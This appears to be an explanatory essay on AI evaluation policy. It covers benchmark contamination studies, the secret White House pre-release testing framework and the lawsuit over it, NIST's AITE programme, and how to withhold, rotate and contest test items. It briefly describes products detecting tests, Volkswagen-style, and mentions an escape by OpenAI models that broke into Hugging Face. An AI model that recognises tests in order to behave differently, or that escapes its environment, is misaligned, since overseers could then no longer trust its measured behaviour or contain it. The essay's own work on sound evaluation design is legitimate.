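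Researchers at West Virginia University found the first evidence of Volkswagen's emissions fraud by fitting portable instruments to diesel cars and driving them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit on the road but passed in the laboratory, so repeating the official test would never have exposed the fraud. The company blamed technical problems for more than a year before it confessed, and it pleaded guilty to criminal charges in 2017.

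A week after the notice, the EPA told car makers that it might test any vehicle under conditions that drivers could reasonably expect to meet in normal use, but it refused to say what the new tests were. The emission limits and the standard test stayed public, so companies still knew what their cars had to achieve, but they could no longer predict every check. The extra tests led the EPA to accuse Fiat Chrysler in January 2017 of failing to disclose software that affected emissions in about 104,000 diesel vehicles. The company's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to a criminal charge in 2022.

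A facility for AI products could divide its material in the same way. It would publish the rule that an assistant must pass on every error report, but withhold the test messages it uses to check whether assistants follow it.

Keeping the questions secret doesn't help if the setting reveals that it's a test. Volkswagen's software might have recognised a test even if the pattern of speeds was secret, as long as the car was on rollers and the steering wheel stayed still. A bank could notice test accounts that are all a week old and never receive a salary, which is another reason to give some of them realistic histories.

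### How language models benefit from published questions

Volkswagen's engineers cheated deliberately. Contamination can give a language model a similar advantage by accident.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) describes a simple way to detect this. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, the first 60% of each question in a public set called MATH-500. The model completed the rest word for word about 55% of the time, but it never did so for questions published after its release. Skill at mathematics doesn't help a model guess the exact wording of the rest of a question, so Qwen had almost certainly seen the public set in training.

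*The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) used a similar idea on SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark that OpenAI later found to be faulty. It gave models the description of a bug, but not the program, and asked which file contained the bug. The best model named the right file for 76% of the benchmark's problems. For problems from software projects outside the benchmark, the best result was 53%. Models evidently know a lot about popular software, but the gap suggests that they also remembered the benchmark. Part of the gap may also exist because some projects have file names that are easier to guess.

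OpenAI audited the same benchmark and found that every leading model it tested, including its own, could reproduce the original repair or specific details of the problem for some tasks.

Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) compared models' scores on public code and on private code the company had obtained from start-ups. GPT-5 solved 23.1% of the public problems and 14.9% of the private ones, and Claude Opus 4.1 solved 22.7% and 17.8%. Some of the gap may exist because the private problems were harder, since nobody had matched the two sets for difficulty. A facility that wants to measure contamination has to match its public and private problems for difficulty before it publishes anything.

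### The framework that the White House kept secret

Contamination is a good reason to withhold test questions, but not the rules of a testing scheme. The White House withheld the rules of one such scheme in August 2026.

An executive order of 2 June gave federal agencies 60 days to set up a classified benchmarking process and an unclassified voluntary framework, as Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) explains. The benchmarking would determine which models count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, developers would give the government up to 30 days of exclusive access to such models, and selected "trusted partners" could also get early access. The tests measure how well models can hack, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026).

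On 3 August, a White House official said the framework was complete. The official acknowledged that it was unclassified but said this didn't mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The next day, officials went through it with selected companies. Only companies that take part will receive the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

*Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that the administration generally left smaller and open-source developers out of its conversations. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) argues that this benefits the large companies, which can plan a release around rules they have read while smaller competitors have to guess at them.

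Developers also know that the government can act quickly outside the voluntary framework. On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export-control directive, and within ninety minutes the public had lost access to two of the company's models worldwide. The department lifted the controls on 30 June.

On 9 September, more than two dozen organisations, from the free-market group Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen, asked the president to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), which led the letter with the Center for Democracy and Technology, wrote that the government should also develop such a framework openly. In its earlier *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret*, the group compared AI with banking, arguing that auditors outside the banks need to know how regulators define a violation.

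Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, had already sued four agencies under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records unless an exemption applies. On 7 August it had asked them for the framework's text, the participants, the terms of participation and the legal basis. It sued on 1 September in the federal court in Washington, arguing that the law entitled its request to fast treatment and that the agencies had not responded. Protect Democracy's *Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) asked the court to order that treatment at once.

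The Protect Democracy complaint separates the procedure from the test content, and the group did not ask for the classified benchmarks or thresholds. It argued that Congress can't oversee a programme whose terms it hasn't seen, that courts can't review actions they can't identify, and that excluded companies can't find out why they were excluded. It also argued that safety researchers couldn't tell whether the government tested for the kind of escape that had led OpenAI's models to break into Hugging Face.

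The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration then refused to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's letter of 30 October. The agencies had found 30 records totaling 60 pages and withheld every page.

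The framework is seven pages long. A draft executive order, which the government cites as the record on its legal authority, is another seven. The remaining 28 records, mostly emails to AI companies, identify trusted partners. The government says it derived those names from confidential customer lists.

The government claims three exemptions for the framework: national security, information protected by a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and privileged communications within government. The national security exemption applies only to properly classified information, which is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. But the government can sometimes classify a document after someone has requested it, so the claim isn't necessarily wrong. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of these claims.

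The government may have good reasons to hide some of this material. Hackers could use a list of trusted partners to work out where to look for the most powerful models. It is much harder to see why the government would hide all of a seven-page procedure when the executive order had already outlined it.

A facility's results can also go unpublished. On 26 June, Senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Publication didn't stop altogether, since NIST lists a later notice about GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released in August. But a laboratory that published findings mainly about foreign products would struggle to show that it treated everyone equally.

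### NIST's middle course

NIST's AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) publishes its tasks, scoring methods and scores but keeps the test data secret, as NIST has long done in its face recognition tests. NIST published the AITE road map on 24 July (NIST 2026).

Outsiders can take part in two ways. A data provider supplies a dataset and a meaningful task, and learns how well leading models perform it. A model provider submits a model and learns how it compares with others on the same data. NIST acts as a neutral intermediary, so model developers never receive the data and can't train on it.

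The programme began with three tests, which NIST's *AITE Overview* describes.

| Test | What the model works on | Trials | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dot control | Images for controlling tiny electronic devices | 641 | Mean squared error |
| Genome variant curation | Images of genetic variants | 10,000 | Average error rate |
| Public safety events | Images that may show an emergency | 3,000 | Detection cost function |

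If the facility publishes its scoring measure, developers can learn which errors count most without seeing the test pictures. Mean squared error, for example, penalises large mistakes more heavily than small ones. A detection cost function combines missed events and false alarms into one figure, with a weight for each. A fire service might count a missed fire as ten times worse than a false alarm, and a company that knew the weights could adjust its model accordingly.

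NIST publishes each model's name, the organisation that submitted it, and its scores with a measure of uncertainty. It posts results for all submitted systems, so a developer can choose not to submit a model but can't hide a bad result after submitting one.

The road map has four phases. In the first, NIST accepts very few new tests and models while it practises working with outsiders. The second adds task types and new ways to evaluate them. The third greatly increases the number of tests and models, and the fourth continues that growth as needs change. NIST eventually wants hundreds of tasks, datasets and subject areas, and a fully automated system. It has set no dates because the timing depends on its capacity and how many organisations join.

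The programme is small so far. It started with results from a single model, and none of its three tests resembles a conversation with a customer. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* warns that scores on these tasks shouldn't be expected to carry over to new data and tasks, and states that NIST doesn't endorse any product. Participation is voluntary, and AITE tests models for their developers rather than products for regulators.

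A bank regulator could still use the same arrangement, supplying 3,000 error reports as a data provider to find out which models recognise them best. It would have to test the banks' assistants separately.

Outsiders also cannot check the labels on secret data. If a data provider mislabelled 5% of the images, every developer would see a puzzling score without being able to find the cause. NIST or an independent expert would have to check the labels for them.

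### What the facility can release, and when

A product facility could go further than AITE by releasing its material in stages.

| Material | When to publish | What to keep back |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and legal requirements | Before any test | Nothing |
| Procedure and pass mark | Before any test | Test dates and account names |
| Scoring code | Fixed rules before the test, instructions for a judge model after retirement | Nothing after retirement |
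| Sample items | Before any test | The rest of the pool |
| Full set of items | After retirement | Private data and attacks that still work |
| Results | After the company has replied | Trade secrets, personal data and faults that criminals could exploit before a repair |

The scoring code needs two publication dates because companies can game one kind of scoring more easily than the other. A program that checks whether a payment exceeded €100 is safe to publish, since a product can pass only by keeping payments to €100 or less. But a company with a judge model's exact instructions could try thousands of phrasings and keep the ones that score best. Until the facility retires the test items, it could withhold those instructions and publish how often the judge model agreed with human experts.

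Publishing retired items lets outsiders check the answer key without spoiling the current test, as it has with school exams. After a 1979 New York law required test makers to release questions, American students began to see the answers to exams they had taken. In 1981, Daniel Lowen, a 17-year-old in Florida, showed that the official answer to a geometry question on the PSAT, a national exam, was wrong. The exam's makers raised about 240,000 scores.

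Results should normally state the product, its version, the date and the range of uncertainty. If a fault lets criminals steal from a bank's customers, the facility could tell the bank at once and publish the details after the repair. It should set a deadline for publication, because otherwise the bank could keep the fault secret by never repairing it. Security researchers often allow 90 days.

### Comparing published and withheld items

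Sample items can also help the facility detect tuning. Suppose it writes 1,000 cases and publishes a randomly chosen half for practice. Random selection makes the two halves about equally hard. A year later, a bank's assistant gets 92% of the published cases right and 81% of the withheld ones.

The standard error of the difference is

√(0.92 × 0.08/500 + 0.81 × 0.19/500) ≈ 0.021

or about 2.1 percentage points. The gap of 11 points is roughly five times as large, and its 95% range runs from about 7 to 15 points. If the assistant were equally good at both halves, chance would produce a gap this wide less than once in a million tests. A gap of two points, by contrast, could easily be luck.

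The facility can check that the halves are equally hard by testing an older product that hasn't changed since before one half was published. If that product scores 80% on both halves, the published cases aren't inherently easier.

The gap doesn't prove that the bank cheated. Its engineers may have practised on the published cases as the facility intended, or the model's supplier may have collected them from the internet without noticing. In either case, the regulator should use the 81%, because the assistant's customers will ask questions that aren't on the published list.

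### How fast a pool of questions wears out

Withheld questions don't stay secret forever, because every test reveals some of them to somebody. If the facility tests the live assistant, the bank's logs record each question. If it tests a sealed copy whose model runs on a supplier's computers, the supplier receives the questions.

Suppose the facility has a pool of 3,000 items and draws 300 at random for each test. The first test exposes 10% of the pool. Later tests draw some items that earlier tests have already exposed, so the exposed share after k tests is 1 − 0.9ᵏ. The table shows this share and the score the assistant would get if it answered 92% of exposed items and 81% of new ones correctly.

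| Earlier tests | Share of the pool exposed | Expected score in the next test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 81.0% |
| 1 | 10% | 82.1% |
| 5 | 41% | 85.5% |
| 10 | 65% | 88.2% |
| 20 | 88% | 90.7% |

With a pass mark of 85%, the assistant would probably fail the first test and more likely than not pass the sixth, even if it had become no better at helping customers. This assumes the worst case, in which everyone who sees an item shares it. Competing banks may not share items, but several might rent the same model, and its supplier would see all their tests. The facility should therefore record which banks and suppliers have seen each item.

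The facility could avoid reusing cases by always drawing from the unused part of the pool, but the pool would run out after ten tests. To keep it full, the facility would have to write 300 new cases per test, which would take 150 hours of expert time if three experts each spent ten minutes on every case. A pool of 30,000 would last longer, since ten random tests would expose less than 10% of it, but preparing it would take 15,000 hours. For most regulators, it would probably be cheaper to keep a moderate pool, using fresh cases for tests that could lead to a penalty and reused ones for routine checks.

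### Contesting a result on unseen items

Suppose the regulator requires 85% on the 500 withheld cases, or 425 correct answers. The bank's assistant got 405 right, or 81%. The bank thinks the answer key is wrong, but it hasn't seen the questions.

A developer can challenge much of a result without seeing the test items. It can use the published procedure to check whether the facility tested the right version, ran the promised number of cases and applied the right pass mark. The facility can also publish a hash of the questions and answer key before the test. Anyone who later sees the items can then confirm that nobody changed the answers after reading the assistant's replies. The facility should add a long random string to the file before hashing it, so that nobody can use the hash to confirm a guess at the file's contents.

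The facility can then show the bank some of the 95 cases that its assistant failed. The facility can't reuse disclosed cases in future tests, so it might send only 20, chosen at random, with the assistant's replies and the official answers. The verdict would change only if at least 20 of the 95 failures (21%) were mistakes. If the bank finds no mistakes in this sample, the share of mistakes among all 95 is probably below 14%, by the same calculation as for tests without failures, and the verdict stands. If it finds five, someone needs to review all 95.

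That reviewer can be an independent expert who keeps the questions secret from the bank. The US Supreme Court considered a similar arrangement in *Detroit Edison v. NLRB* (1979). Employees had failed an aptitude test for a better job, and their union wanted the questions. The company agreed to show them to a psychologist chosen by the union, but not to the union itself, because it feared they would leak. The Court ruled that the labour board was wrong to order the company to give the questions directly to the union.

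A bank could likewise choose an expert whom the facility accepts, who would sign a confidentiality agreement and promise not to work on banks' AI products for some time afterwards. The expert should review the passes too, because a faulty answer key can also give credit for wrong replies. If the review turns eight failures into passes and three passes into failures, for example, the score rises to 410 out of 500, or 82%, and the bank still fails.

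The arrangement disadvantages the bank because its engineers know best why the assistant answered as it did, but the expert can't discuss the secret cases with them. British national security cases have a similar problem, since a special advocate who has seen secret evidence can't normally discuss it with the person accused. The 20 disclosed cases reduce the problem for the bank, because the engineers can explain those and the expert can look for the same pattern in the rest.

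The bank might prefer a new test on 500 fresh cases. This is fair if something went wrong the first time, but unlimited retests would make it easier to pass by luck. An assistant that is right 81% of the time has about a 1% chance of reaching 85% in one test, and about a 6% chance of doing so at least once in five. The regulator could allow one retest of the same version and require changes to the product before any further retests.

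If the bank goes to court, the judge may be able to read the questions in private. American judges can do this with disputed government records under the Freedom of Information Act, so the judge in Protect Democracy's case could read the framework without showing it to the group.

A court may still refuse to let a regulator rely on a score that nobody independent can check. Houston's school district used scores from a private company's secret formula in decisions about dismissing teachers. In 2017, a federal judge let the teachers' lawsuit continue because they had no meaningful way to verify their scores. The judge accepted that the company could keep its formula secret, but wrote that the proper remedy would then be to overturn the district's policy. A regulator that refused every independent check of its questions could lose in the same way. It would then have to let the bank's assistant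 stay on the market, unless it had other evidence against the assistant.
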